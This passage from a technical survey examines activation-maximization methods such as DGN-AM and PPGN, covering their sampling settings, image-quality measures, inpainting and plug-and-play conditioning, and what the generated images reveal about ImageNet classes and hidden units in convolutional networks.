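| 0 | The chain does not mix, as in DGN-AM |
| 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ | The chain moves from one planetarium to another |
| 10⁻³ | More abstract images |
| 10⁻¹ | The chain moves among generic images and ignores the class |

The description of the 10⁻³ images comes from the instructions for the released *Plug and Play Generative Networks* code. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best quality and variety for many classes.

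It is odd that such small weights have any visible effect. Under the printed update, a weight of 10⁻⁵ moves the code 0.001% of the way toward $E(G(h))$ at each step, or about 0.2% in 200 steps. With a weight of 10⁻¹¹, the prior step on an ordinary entry would be lost to rounding. The program probably multiplies the whole update by another factor, which would explain the effect. The code's instructions list "epsilon1, epsilon2, epsilon3 or learning rates" as settings to tune for users' own networks, but the printed formula has no learning rate. Such a factor would not make the noise significant, because it would enlarge the prior step equally, and $\varepsilon_1$ is a trillion times $\varepsilon_3$.

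The chain keeps moving even without noise, and on the project's web page Nguyen and colleagues call the fast mixing "a bit weird and surprising". Two properties of the update may explain it. First, the gradient of the log-softmax shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, which leaves the prior step to move the code until the confidence falls again. Second, the prior step never quite reaches zero, because the round trip is inexact even for real photographs, and it is not guaranteed to be the gradient of any function, so the ascent need not settle on a peak. This explanation fits the experiment with $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, but nobody has tested it directly.

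Users can get more variety by starting each run from a different random code, collecting many images along one chain, or switching the class partway through. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest running chains with different $\varepsilon$ settings, although they used one setting for their published comparisons.

### Measured quality and variety

Nguyen and colleagues scored images from Noiseless Joint PPGN-h with three measures. Inception accuracy is the share of generated images that Inception, a Google image classifier, assigns to the intended class. The Inception score uses the same classifier but ignores the intended class:

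$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the prediction for one image differs from the average prediction over all images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, it can't exceed 1,000. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several scales. Its average over pairs of images within a class is lower when the class is more varied.

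| Images | Size | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Classes counted as diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, shrunk | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | Not reported | Not reported | 847 |

The last column shows how many of the 1,000 classes are more varied than the least varied class of real photographs. AC-GAN, which Odena, Olah and Shlens introduced in 2016, is a generative adversarial network that receives the class as an input. It had produced the highest-resolution ImageNet images until then.

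PPGN's images were far easier to recognize than AC-GAN's. PPGN followed the gradients of CaffeNet and a different network scored the images, so the comparison isn't circular. But both classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet classes, so they may share some biases. PPGN also probably favors typical examples of a class, which are easier to classify than a random photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues describe PPGN and AC-GAN as similarly diverse, with 829 classes passing the diversity threshold for PPGN and 847 for AC-GAN. But PPGN's count was measured on larger images, and it falls to 770 at AC-GAN's image size. The threshold is also low, since a class only has to be more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet.

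PPGN falls much further short of real photographs on Inception score than on accuracy, partly because the score is an exponential. The logarithm of the score is 4.1 for PPGN and 5.35 for the photographs, a ratio of about 77%, close to the ratio of the accuracies. Within-class similarity is more than twice as high for PPGN's images as for the photographs, and a side-by-side display of 60 real and 60 generated volcanoes shows much less variety in the generated ones.

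The table has no row for DGN-AM, so the claim that PPGN produces more varied images than its predecessor rests entirely on comparisons by eye. These comparisons are convincing for the classes pictured, such as cardoons, but they don't show how large the gain was across all 1,000 classes.

Some displays are also selective. For the large grids of volcanoes and pool tables, Nguyen and colleagues generated 2,000 images by running ten chains of 200 steps each. They discarded every image that the classifier gave a class probability below 0.97 and picked 400 of the rest at random. This filter removes failures and transitions between kinds of image, so the grids don't represent what a chain typically produces. The 400 images also come from only ten starting codes, and successive images in a chain resemble each other. Other displays avoid these problems by showing the final image of separate 200-step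 chains, including one randomly chosen image for each of 120 random classes.

"Plug and Play Generative Networks" gives two explanations for why PPGN did better than the generative adversarial networks of its time. First, those networks often lose whole kinds of image because the adversarial loss doesn't penalize omissions, whereas $G$ has to reconstruct every training photograph from its code, which discourages them. Second, fc6 features come from training on labeled photographs, so they may be more meaningful than codes learned without labels. The paper suggests testing this second explanation with random features or codes from principal component analysis, but does not do so.

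Image generators have since improved greatly. In 2018, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan reported an Inception score of 166.5 for BigGAN at 128 × 128, compared with 47.7 for PPGN at the same size. Public systems now make photorealistic pictures from written descriptions.

### Filling in missing pixels

Because PPGN combines separate terms, a user can add conditions of other kinds. In inpainting, part of an image is missing and the method has to fill it in. Nguyen and colleagues removed a random square of 100 × 100 pixels from a 227 × 227 photograph, about 19% of the image, and chose the class, such as "volcano", themselves. In each forward pass, they overwrote the generated image with the real pixels wherever these were available:

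$$x \leftarrow M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot x_{real}$$

$M$ is one inside the hole and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The classifier and the encoder receive an image that is real outside the hole, and the gradients change the code to improve the filling.

This usually produced the right kind of object, but its edges often didn't line up with the surroundings. The explanation Nguyen and colleagues give is that fc6 mostly encodes global structure, so the code has little control over exact positions. Their second version, PPGN-context, adds a cost on the mismatch outside the hole and moves $h$ to reduce it:

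$$\lVert (1-M) \odot x_{real} - (1-M) \odot x \rVert^2$$

The fillings then matched their surroundings better. The fill tool in Photoshop CS6, which copies and blends patches from elsewhere in the picture, often matched local texture better than PPGN-context did. But in many cases PPGN-context was better at restoring an object, such as a bird or a bell pepper. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the concepts and hasn't merely memorized images. The evidence is thin, since they supplied the class and judged the examples by eye. A generator that had memorized typical birds could also fill the hole with one.

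### Swapping the condition network

The method is called "plug and play" because the prior and the class term come from separate networks. Any network that gives a gradient with respect to its input image can serve as $C$, and neither $G$ nor $E$ needs further training. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the ImageNet classifier with either a scene classifier or an image-captioning network, and they also used hidden units as targets. Several conditions can act at once because their log probabilities add.

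The generator still limits the images that can be produced with a new condition network. According to the project page, results should be good when the two networks were trained on similar photographs, and worse the more their training photographs differ. The code's instructions add that users have to find new weights for the terms of the sampling update with each condition network.

Gabriel Goh had already used DGN-AM this way in a 2016 project, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, that combined its generator with a network Yahoo had released for detecting pornographic images. *Updating the generator in PPGN-h with gradients flowing through the encoder* (Pakdaman, 2018) later modified PPGN's training procedure.

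The best-known method with a similar name, Plug and Play Language Models (*PPLM*), is for text. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues released its code, and Jason Yosinski worked on both PPLM and Plug and Play Generative Networks. In PPLM, a large language model serves as the prior, and a much smaller attribute model, such as one that detects a topic, supplies the condition. Gradients from the attribute model shift the language model's internal activations as it generates text. The language model needs no further training, so people without the hardware to train one can still steer it.

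In 2021, artists and programmers used a similar loop to make pictures from text. They searched the input of a generator such as BigGAN for an image that scored highly with CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. PPGN's captioning version had the same structure, but CLIP was much better at matching pictures to captions than the captioning network PPGN used.

Diffusion models are the closest relative in mathematical terms. As Zheng and Li explain in *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme*, a fixed process gradually adds noise to a clean image, and the reverse process turns white noise back into one. The reverse process relies on a denoiser, and therefore on the score. To make an image of a chosen class, a technique called classifier guidance adds a classifier's gradient at each step:

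$$\nabla \log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla \log p(y|x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image and $s$ is the guidance strength, which has the same role as the ratio of $\varepsilon_2$ to $\varepsilon_1$ in PPGN. The sum comes from Bayes' rule, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that diffusion researchers took it from PPGN.

Diffusion models also work well with a denoiser on pixels, where PPGN-x had failed. PPGN-x used a single noise level, so it faced the trade-off between too much and too little training noise that Alain and Bengio had described. A diffusion model steps through many noise levels, settling the layout of the image while the noise is heavy and adding details as the noise fades.

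The two-part update is still used to edit images. *H-Edit*, a 2025 method built on diffusion models, uses Langevin sampling and splits each step into a "reconstruction" term that preserves the original image and an "editing" term that makes the change the user asked for.

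## What the images showed about ImageNet classes and other output units

Nguyen and colleagues used the images to draw several conclusions about what networks learn. They checked two of these, one about a video classifier and one about a captioning network, on real videos and photographs. Later work by other researchers bears on three more: whether classifiers learn the overall shape of objects, how much they use the background, and why some classes look alike. The rest are based on how the images look.

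### Whole objects

For CaffeNet's class units, earlier methods mostly produced images of scattered object parts, while DGN-AM often produced the whole object, such as a single, centered table lamp with its shade and base. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network captures "a great amount of fine detail and global structure" even in its last layer. This went against their 2014 suggestion that classifiers learn mainly parts and textures.

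The whole objects in the 2016 images don't by themselves show that the units prefer whole objects. Pieces of a pepper already excited the "bell pepper" unit strongly, and the 2016 work changed the prior, not the unit. An fc6 code sets the layout of the whole picture, so at least some of that wholeness probably comes from the generator. The generator can't account for all of it, since networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained on cut-up photographs produced images of cut-up objects.

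A preferred image also doesn't show which of its features the unit needs. An image of a complete bird contains a beak, an eye and a wing, so a unit that only adds up evidence for these parts, wherever they are, would respond strongly to it.

The BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) score small patches of an image separately and average the scores, which discards the position of each patch. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about as often as AlexNet. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy therefore doesn't require global structure, although AlexNet could still use it.

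*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people, AlexNet and three other classifiers on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and between 17.2% and 31.2% for each of the other classifiers.

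In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) removed the usual texture instead. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right answer for none of 20 glass figurines, one of 40 outline drawings, and 15 of 40 black silhouettes. The silhouette results show that the network can use some contour information. To find out what kind, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that VGG-19, a deeper classifier, had recognized. The right label stayed in VGG-19's top five for five of the six. People who saw the rearranged shapes for one second named only 23% of them, compared with 97% of intact shapes. When the outlines were given jagged edges, people could still recognize the shapes but the network could not.

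Researchers still dispute the role of texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the mixed images of Geirhos and colleagues also spread the texture over the background, and that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. In their own test, they suppressed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 classifier kept 83% of its accuracy when they cut the photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and 80% when they smoothed away the texture. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%.

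These studies disagree about texture, but they all suggest that classifiers of this period can mostly recognize objects without relying on their overall arrangement. The arrangement may still raise a unit's activation. In the scrambling test, VGG-19 gave the right label a probability about 2.3 times as high, on average, when the silhouette was intact. A search that keeps increasing the activation can exploit even a modest advantage like this, so whole objects can appear in the preferred images of a unit that responds mainly to parts.

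### Grass and other context

DGN-AM's image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, and studies with real photographs make it plausible that the unit responds to the grass. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021) and its successor, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), researchers picked the five most important internal features for each class and showed crowd workers pictures of what each feature responds to. The workers decided whether this was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. In the 2022 paper, they placed 630 of the 5,000 features outside the main object. At least one such feature appeared in 357 of the 1,000 classes, and in 15 classes all five were outside the main object.

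A more direct test is to show a classifier the context without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) includes photographs that show only the context of a class, yet four ImageNet classifiers assign them to that class. These are chosen examples, so they show that the error happens but not how often. BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because ImageNet's tench photographs typically show someone holding up the fish.

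Newer systems still rely on context to some extent when recognizing objects. *SpurLens* (2025) measured how much context changes the rate at which five multimodal models, which take both images and text, recognize an object. For the black grouse, grass had the largest effect in all five models, changing the recognition rate by 14.7 to 18 percentage points. For bees, the largest change in any model was 6 points.

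None of these studies examined CaffeNet's "lawn mower" unit. Determining whether it responds to the mower, the lawn, or both would require photographs of mowers on other surfaces and of lawns without mowers.

### Why some classes gave texture instead of objects

Many of the images DGN-AM generated for ImageNet classes do not show a complete object. Among 120 randomly chosen examples, those for dog breeds often show blobs of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs, and a school bus may sit at the side of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether this was a failure of DGN-AM or a property of the units. They suspected that the training photographs were the cause, because some classes contain few canonical images, which show the complete object in a typical view.

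They compared five classes whose synthetic images were not canonical with five whose images often were:

| Class | Canonical training photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Not canonical |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Not canonical |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Not canonical |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Not canonical |
| Cup | 18% | Not canonical |
| Joystick | 19% | Often canonical |
| Lipstick | 29% | Often canonical |
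| Table lamp | 31% | Often canonical |
| Beacon | 39% | Often canonical |
| Brambling | 49% | Often canonical |

The two groups don't overlap, but ten classes are few, and cup and joystick are only one point apart.

Nguyen and colleagues then split each of the first five classes in two, with the canonical photographs in one new class and all the others in the second. They added altered copies of the images until each new class had about 1,300, like the other ImageNet classes, and trained a new classifier on the resulting 1,005 classes.

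DGN-AM's images for the canonical classes now showed a complete school bus with wheels and windows, and an Irish terrier and a tabby, both standing. The images for the other five classes looked much like the earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the method shows what the units have learned, and that a unit produces non-canonical images when its training photographs are too varied to have a standard view.

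The experiment is good evidence that the method can draw a standing terrier when a unit has learned to respond to one. It is weaker evidence about why the original units produced texture. The new classifier had to tell canonical school buses from other school buses, so its labels rewarded it for learning what a full view looks like, which the original labels did not. The canonical classes were also unusually uniform. Two percent of 1,300 photographs is only about 26, so the canonical school bus class consisted mostly of altered copies of the same few pictures, and a unit trained on them could hardly have learned anything else. Still, the simplest reading of the results is that a unit's images resemble the majority of its training photographs.

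### Classes that look the same

For some pairs of classes, such as hartebeest and impala, baboon and macaque, or Indian and African elephants, people can hardly tell the images apart. To see whether the method was at fault, Nguyen and colleagues compared four synthetic images for each unit with the four training photographs that activate it most. Any differences between two classes appeared in both sets. Bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs, and impalas had longer horns and yellower skin than hartebeests. The two elephants were almost indistinguishable in the photographs as well.

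The objective also explains part of the resemblance. DGN-AM maximizes a logit, but which of two classes a classifier favors depends on the difference between their logits:

$$\log \frac{s_i}{s_j} = a_i - a_j$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one picture gives the Indian elephant a logit of 40 and the African elephant 39, while a second gives them 25 and 15. DGN-AM would choose the first picture because its Indian elephant logit is higher, although that picture makes the Indian elephant only 2.7 times as probable as the African, compared with about 22,000 times for the second. Maximizing the logit therefore favors the features that excite the unit most, including those that all elephants share, whether or not they distinguish the two species.

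Nguyen and colleagues tried maximizing the softmax probability instead and obtained distinctive patterns for the two elephants. They called this result preliminary and did not publish the images. They later suggested another way to study such a pair, by raising the "impala" unit while lowering the "hartebeest" unit.

Similarity between classes may also explain why CaffeNet classifies some of them poorly. Nguyen and colleagues compared images for the 15 classes that CaffeNet classified most accurately with images for the 15 it classified least accurately, and the second set looked just as good. They inferred that the units had learned their classes well and that the errors came from pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

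*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) supports this account without using synthetic images. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, where "sunglass" means a lens for starting fires with sunlight. The photographs in that class show ordinary sunglasses, so the "sunglass" and "sunglasses" classes contain the same object. The "tiger cat" class, meant for striped domestic cats, has many pictures of tigers. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, labeled 23.8% of the class's training images as tigers and 57.2% as tabby cats, which have their own class. The elephant classes overlap with a third class, "tusker", which means an animal with tusks. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) points out that every African elephant also belongs in that class.

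Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 overlapping classes into groups. OpenCLIP correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images in these classes and 86.6% in the others. The gap overstates the effect of the overlap, because they looked for the groups among classes on which another classifier made many errors.

### More kinds of cardoon and volcano

For the "cardoon" unit, DGN-AM produced only close-ups, while PPGN's images vary in composition and look more like a random selection of ImageNet's cardoon photographs.

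The grid of 400 volcanoes shows how much images within one class can vary. Nguyen and colleagues describe dormant and active volcanoes, from black to fiery orange, with one peak or two. Some rise above scree or green forest and others above glaciers with crevasses, under skies from midday blue through sunset to night.

Each image in the grid has a "volcano" probability of at least 0.97, so the classifier accepts all these variations, whereas a single preferred image could have suggested that it depends on glowing lava. But the grid doesn't show which kinds of volcano image activate the unit most, and it can't show what the unit fails to recognize, because the filter removed every image below the threshold. Readers have to judge by eye how closely the generated varieties match the unit's actual range.

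### Images across training and data size

Activation maximization can show how preferred images change during training, which photographs alone show less well. Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet from scratch, saved a copy every 10,000 training steps and ran DGN-AM on each copy. The images began blurry and became clearer as the network's accuracy rose, mainly over the first 200,000 steps. According to the survey, lower layers tend to settle sooner than higher ones.

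Early in training, the images for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue sea. They gradually changed to show the clothing itself by about 300,000 steps. A natural explanation is that the network first used the background, which is easy to detect and usually appears with trunks, and learned the garment later. This explanation is based on one unit's images in a video. Nguyen and colleagues report no test of it, such as running copies of the network saved during training on photographs of trunks away from water.

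They also trained two networks on random fractions of ImageNet until both had memorized their training photographs:

| Share of ImageNet used | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% |

All three networks had the same number of training updates, so the one with a tenth of the data went through its photographs ten times as often. The images from the two overfitted networks were recognizable but worse than those from the fully trained one.

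Nguyen and colleagues drew two conclusions from these results. The first is that networks that generalize better roughly tend to give better images, although image quality doesn't follow accuracy from class to class within one network. The second is that the generator isn't limited to networks like the one whose features it learned to invert, since poorly trained networks still gave sensible pictures. The first conclusion is less secure. DGN-AM gives its best images when the target network is the encoder itself, and an overfitted network differs more from the encoder than a well-trained one does. Some of the decline in image quality could come from that mismatch instead of from worse features. With three networks and no numerical measure of image quality, the experiment can't separate the two causes.

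### Scenes and captions

The generator was trained only on ImageNet, most of whose classes are objects. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on an AlexNet that classifies scenes. That network was trained on MIT Places, which has 2.5 million photographs in 205 categories, and it classifies 50.1% of images correctly. DGN-AM produced recognizable images of ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas for the network's output units, and PPGN later did the same for classes such as "alley" and "hotel room".

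Nguyen and colleagues describe these as types of image the generator had never seen. That is true of the labels but only partly true of the pictures, since ImageNet also has classes such as "prison" and "movie theater", and many of its objects appear in rooms and streets. The result is good evidence that one generator can work with classifiers trained on different datasets, provided the architecture stays the same.

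Captions are a harder condition. Nguyen and colleagues attached a captioning network called LRCN, which describes an image one word at a time. The probability of a whole caption is a product over its words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\text{caption}|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

PPGN follows the gradient of this sum instead of the class term. Many of the images fit the text. Captions with a red car and a blue car gave different pictures, as did "oranges" and "a pile of oranges". The method could also draw "tarmac", "silhouette" and "woman", none of which is an ImageNet class. But the images were worse than those for ImageNet classes.

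Other captions failed. Nguyen and colleagues mention "people" and "giraffe" and point out that neither is a category in the generator's training set. That can't be the whole explanation, given that "woman" worked. They offer three further possibilities:

- A caption has 10 to 15 words, and the gradients from different words may conflict.
- LRCN is easy to fool. Some of the images were unrecognizable but still gave captions a high score, like the fooling images of 2014.
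- AlexNet and LRCN together make a deep stack of layers, which may weaken the gradient.

A fourth possible explanation is that LRCN receives an image as the softmax output of an AlexNet, a list of 1,000 class probabilities. Giraffe is not one of those classes, so the captioner can only recognize a giraffe from a pattern of other animals and objects, which gives the search little guidance. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

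### Two findings confirmed on real inputs

LRCN also exists as a video classifier. A convolutional network processes each frame, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, combines the results. The classifier was trained on UCF-101, which contains 13,320 videos of 101 human activities. Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to synthesize a 160-frame video for each output unit. Individual frames looked sensible, though not as good as the best class images. Successive frames didn't form a smooth sequence, and a video for basketball looked like unrelated moments from a game.

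This suggested that the order of frames had little effect on the network's output. The synthesized videos alone would be weak evidence, because a search that changes many frames at once might fail to produce smooth motion for any network. Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the frames of real videos from UCF-101 and found that the network's top label usually stayed much the same. They report no figures, but the test uses no generator, so it confirms the finding independently. The network's recurrent part could have used the order, but this may have been unnecessary, since a single frame of a basketball court is enough to identify the activity.

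Nguyen and colleagues also used DGN-AM to look for images that would make the captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees with no bird in them. They then tested a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly. After they removed the bird with Photoshop, the network still included a bird in its caption.

The edited photograph rules out the generator as the source of the error, but it is a single case, and the survey doesn't report how often this happens. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a strong link between birds and branches, either in the part that processes images or in the part that produces language. The image part is a plausible source because its AlexNet has many bird classes and ImageNet often shows birds on branches. If empty branches raise the probabilities of those classes,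 the language part receives evidence of a bird that isn't there. A related effect appeared in the 2025 *SpurLens* tests of multimodal models, where branches were the strongest cue for the ruffed grouse in three of the five models, with gaps of 26.7 to 40.7 percentage points.

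## What the images showed about hidden units

Anyone can compare a class unit's preferred images with photographs of that class. Hidden units, such as those in conv5 or fc6, have no labels to check against because nobody chose what they should respond to. This is a large part of why researchers synthesize images for these units, but it also means that a misleading image could go unnoticed.

### Every layer of CaffeNet

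By 2016, researchers had a rough idea of what the layers do. Units near the input respond to corners and textures, and units in the middle layers respond to single objects such as faces and chairs. Existing images for hidden units in the fully connected layers looked alien and were hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues didn't assume DGN-AM would do better, because its generator had learned to produce full-size ImageNet photographs, whereas a hidden unit might respond most to something small that doesn't look like an object.

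A convolutional unit also sees only part of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much by sliding an 11 × 11 patch over photographs and recording where it changed a unit's activation. For an ImageNet classifier with the AlexNet design, they found the following sizes, each the side of a square in pixels:

| Layer | Region a unit can see | Region that affects it in practice |
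|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 70.3 |

A pool5 unit depends mainly on about a tenth of the area of a 227 × 227 image. When DGN-AM searches for the preferred image of a convolutional unit, pixels outside the unit's receptive field contribute nothing to the gradient. The generator still fills them in because it always produces a whole image. Nguyen and colleagues show the images for each layer at the size of its units' receptive fields.

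The DGN-AM paper took example units from all eight layers of CaffeNet and compared DGN-AM with the same group's earlier multifaceted method, which starts from an average of similar photographs and uses hand-designed priors. The two methods often agreed on what a unit detects. A feature that appears under two quite different priors is less likely to be an artifact of either. DGN-AM's colors and textures looked more realistic, and it didn't need averaged photographs to start from.

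Faces were the exception, and DGN-AM drew both human and animal ones poorly in units from layers 4, 5 and 6. The main text lists three such units, and a caption in the supplement lists four. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why the faces came out badly. ImageNet has very few classes for people, which could account for the human faces, but it has more than a hundred dog breeds, so this can't explain the animal ones. The discriminator responds mostly to local texture, so it may have done little to make the generator place the eyes and nose correctly. People also notice small errors in a face that they would overlook in a plant.

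The images for units in fc6 and fc7 seemed to blend different objects. The multifaceted method had produced similar blends for an ImageNet classifier, and DGN-AM produced them for CaffeNet and a network that classifies scenes. The simplest explanation is that these units respond to several unrelated things. The search could also be partly responsible, because it may raise the activation by combining things that no photograph would show together.

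### A comparison with labels from people

The scene network allowed a check against human labels, because Zhou and colleagues had already used real photographs to work out what many of its hidden units detect. They ran about 200,000 photographs through the network, took the ones that excited each unit most, and used the sliding patch to find the region responsible. Paid workers then looked at 60 of these regions for each unit, named the common theme, and marked the regions that didn't fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colors through textures and object parts to whole scenes.

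A unit's precision is the share of its 60 regions that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. In pool5 of the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did, although the training labels named only scenes. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, each unit preferring a particular kind. (These counts treat a filter as one unit wherever it sits in the grid, as do the numbered conv5 units below.)

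For some conv5 units, Nguyen and colleagues placed five of the highlighted photographs, with the workers' label, next to five DGN-AM images. They concluded that both methods identify the same feature. DGN-AM used no photographs from the scene dataset, and its generator was trained only on ImageNet.

In one case the synthetic images added something. The workers' label for unit 106 refers to television screens, but DGN-AM's images suggested that the unit also responds to people on television. Such a discovery would make synthesis worthwhile, but the people, like the grass under the lawn mower, could have come from the generator. Testing the unit on photographs of blank screens, and of people away from any screen, would show which explanation is right. The overall comparison also wasn't blind, because Nguyen and colleagues judged the synthetic images with the labels beside them. A stricter test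 would have asked new workers to label the synthetic images without seeing the original labels.

### PPGN conditioned on a hidden unit

PPGN uses a softmax to turn a hidden unit's activation into a probability, as it does for a class. For conv5, Nguyen and colleagues took the softmax across the 256 filters at one grid position, so the search raises the chosen filter's activation and lowers those of its strongest competitors there.

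The grids for the two units each contain 400 images, made in the same way as the volcano grid and kept only if their probability was at least 0.97. To reach that threshold, the chosen filter would need a value of about 9 if the other 255 filters were all at zero, and a higher value if any of them were active. The grids therefore show images in which the chosen filter is much more active than the others at the same position, which are not always the images that excite it most. Images that strongly excite both this filter and another one would tend to be excluded.

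Yosinski and colleagues had already identified unit 196 as a face detector. Its grid contains human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as masks, dog faces, houses whose windows resemble eye sockets, and a picture of what looks like green hair above a flesh-colored patch. The grid for unit 243, which the same researchers had identified as a text detector, contains many kinds of text.

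DGN-AM and the older methods produced either one type of image per unit or more variety at lower quality. The grid for unit 196 clearly improves on both and suggests that this kind of generator can draw recognizable faces when the search explores widely enough. Nguyen and colleagues argue that unexpected facets such as the windows can help predict where a network will fail. Responding to windows would be a weakness in a face detector, and it would be easy to test for with photographs of houses, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report doing so.

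Both units were chosen because earlier work had found them easy to interpret. Two filters out of 256 can't show how many conv5 units have a theme a person could name.

### Asking people what they see

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran PPGN on thousands of units and asked people about the resulting images. Anh Nguyen, first author of the DGN-AM and PPGN papers, was a co-author. The researchers describe the experiment as the first quantitative assessment of activation maximization images.

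Using the released code and its default settings, they generated 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a 10 × 10 panel. The experiment covered all 256 conv5 units, a random half of the fc6 units (2,048), and 995 of the 1,000 output units; they left out the other five by mistake. Five or six people judged each panel, saying whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, naming it simply, for example "fish" instead of "goldfish". The training examples included panels whose images shared only a color, a shape or a texture, for which the correct answer was "no".

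| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement on the name | Name matches the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |

The last two columns cover only the units that reached 80% agreement. That is about 590 output units, but only 11 in conv5 and about 63 in fc6.

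The output units are a useful control because each was trained to detect a named class. People agreed on an object for only 59% of them, so the procedure misses many units that detect one. Even if it missed hidden units at the same rate, the corrected share of units that detect an object would be only about 7% in conv5 and 5% in fc6.

The few hidden units that passed were probably not all flukes. If five people each said "yes" at random 21% or 22% of the time, at least four would say "yes" to slightly under 1% of units. The observed shares are about four or five times as high, and people mostly gave the same name. Everyone took conv5 unit 183, one of the successes, to show dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever.

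### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues then asked whether units that look like object detectors are selective for one class. They recorded the activations of conv5, fc6 and fc7 units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and computed several selectivity measures for the same units.

The measures disagreed. Some fc6 and fc7 units looked almost perfectly selective on precision, here the largest share of the 60 most activating photographs that belongs to a single class. Many also did well on another common measure, which compares the unit's mean activation on class $A$ with its mean on everything else:

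$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

No hidden unit responded more strongly to every photograph of one class than to any photograph outside it. The closest was an fc7 unit that responded more strongly to 8% of the Monarch butterfly photographs than to any photograph of something else.

Unit 1199 in fc6 is an example of the conflict. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show Monarch butterflies. It scores 0.92 on the second measure, which means its mean activation on Monarchs is about 24 times its mean on everything else. Zhou and colleagues required a precision above 0.75, so by their standard it is a Monarch detector. But those 59 photographs are only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data, and 72 others don't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates Monarchs from the rest,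 and about 99% of the photographs above it show something else.

The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch, and even a fairly informative unit will mostly respond to other things. The threshold maximizes the share of Monarchs above it minus the share of other photographs above it, which is 0.82 for this unit. A unit that responded to 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other photographs would also have a difference of 0.82. It would respond to about 1,100 Monarchs and 58,000 other photographs, so 98% of its responses would be to something else.

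Gale and colleagues are right that such a unit isn't a butterfly detector. They suggest that it responds to unknown features that occur more often in Monarchs than in other classes. Activation maximization explores only the top of a unit's activation range, so the preferred images for a unit like this could show only butterflies and miss almost everything that excites it moderately.

The measures also differ for two other units. Fc7 unit 0 has almost the same mean-based score for "maypole" (0.813) as for "chainsaw" (0.808), but the most common class among its top photographs is "orangutan". People saw dogs in the images for conv5 unit 183, but the class with the highest mean-based score for that unit is "monitor". Gale and colleagues found similar problems in newer networks. They tested filters in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had labeled as bus detectors, and at least 40 of the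 100 photographs that most activated each filter did not show a bus.

### Why so few units showed an object

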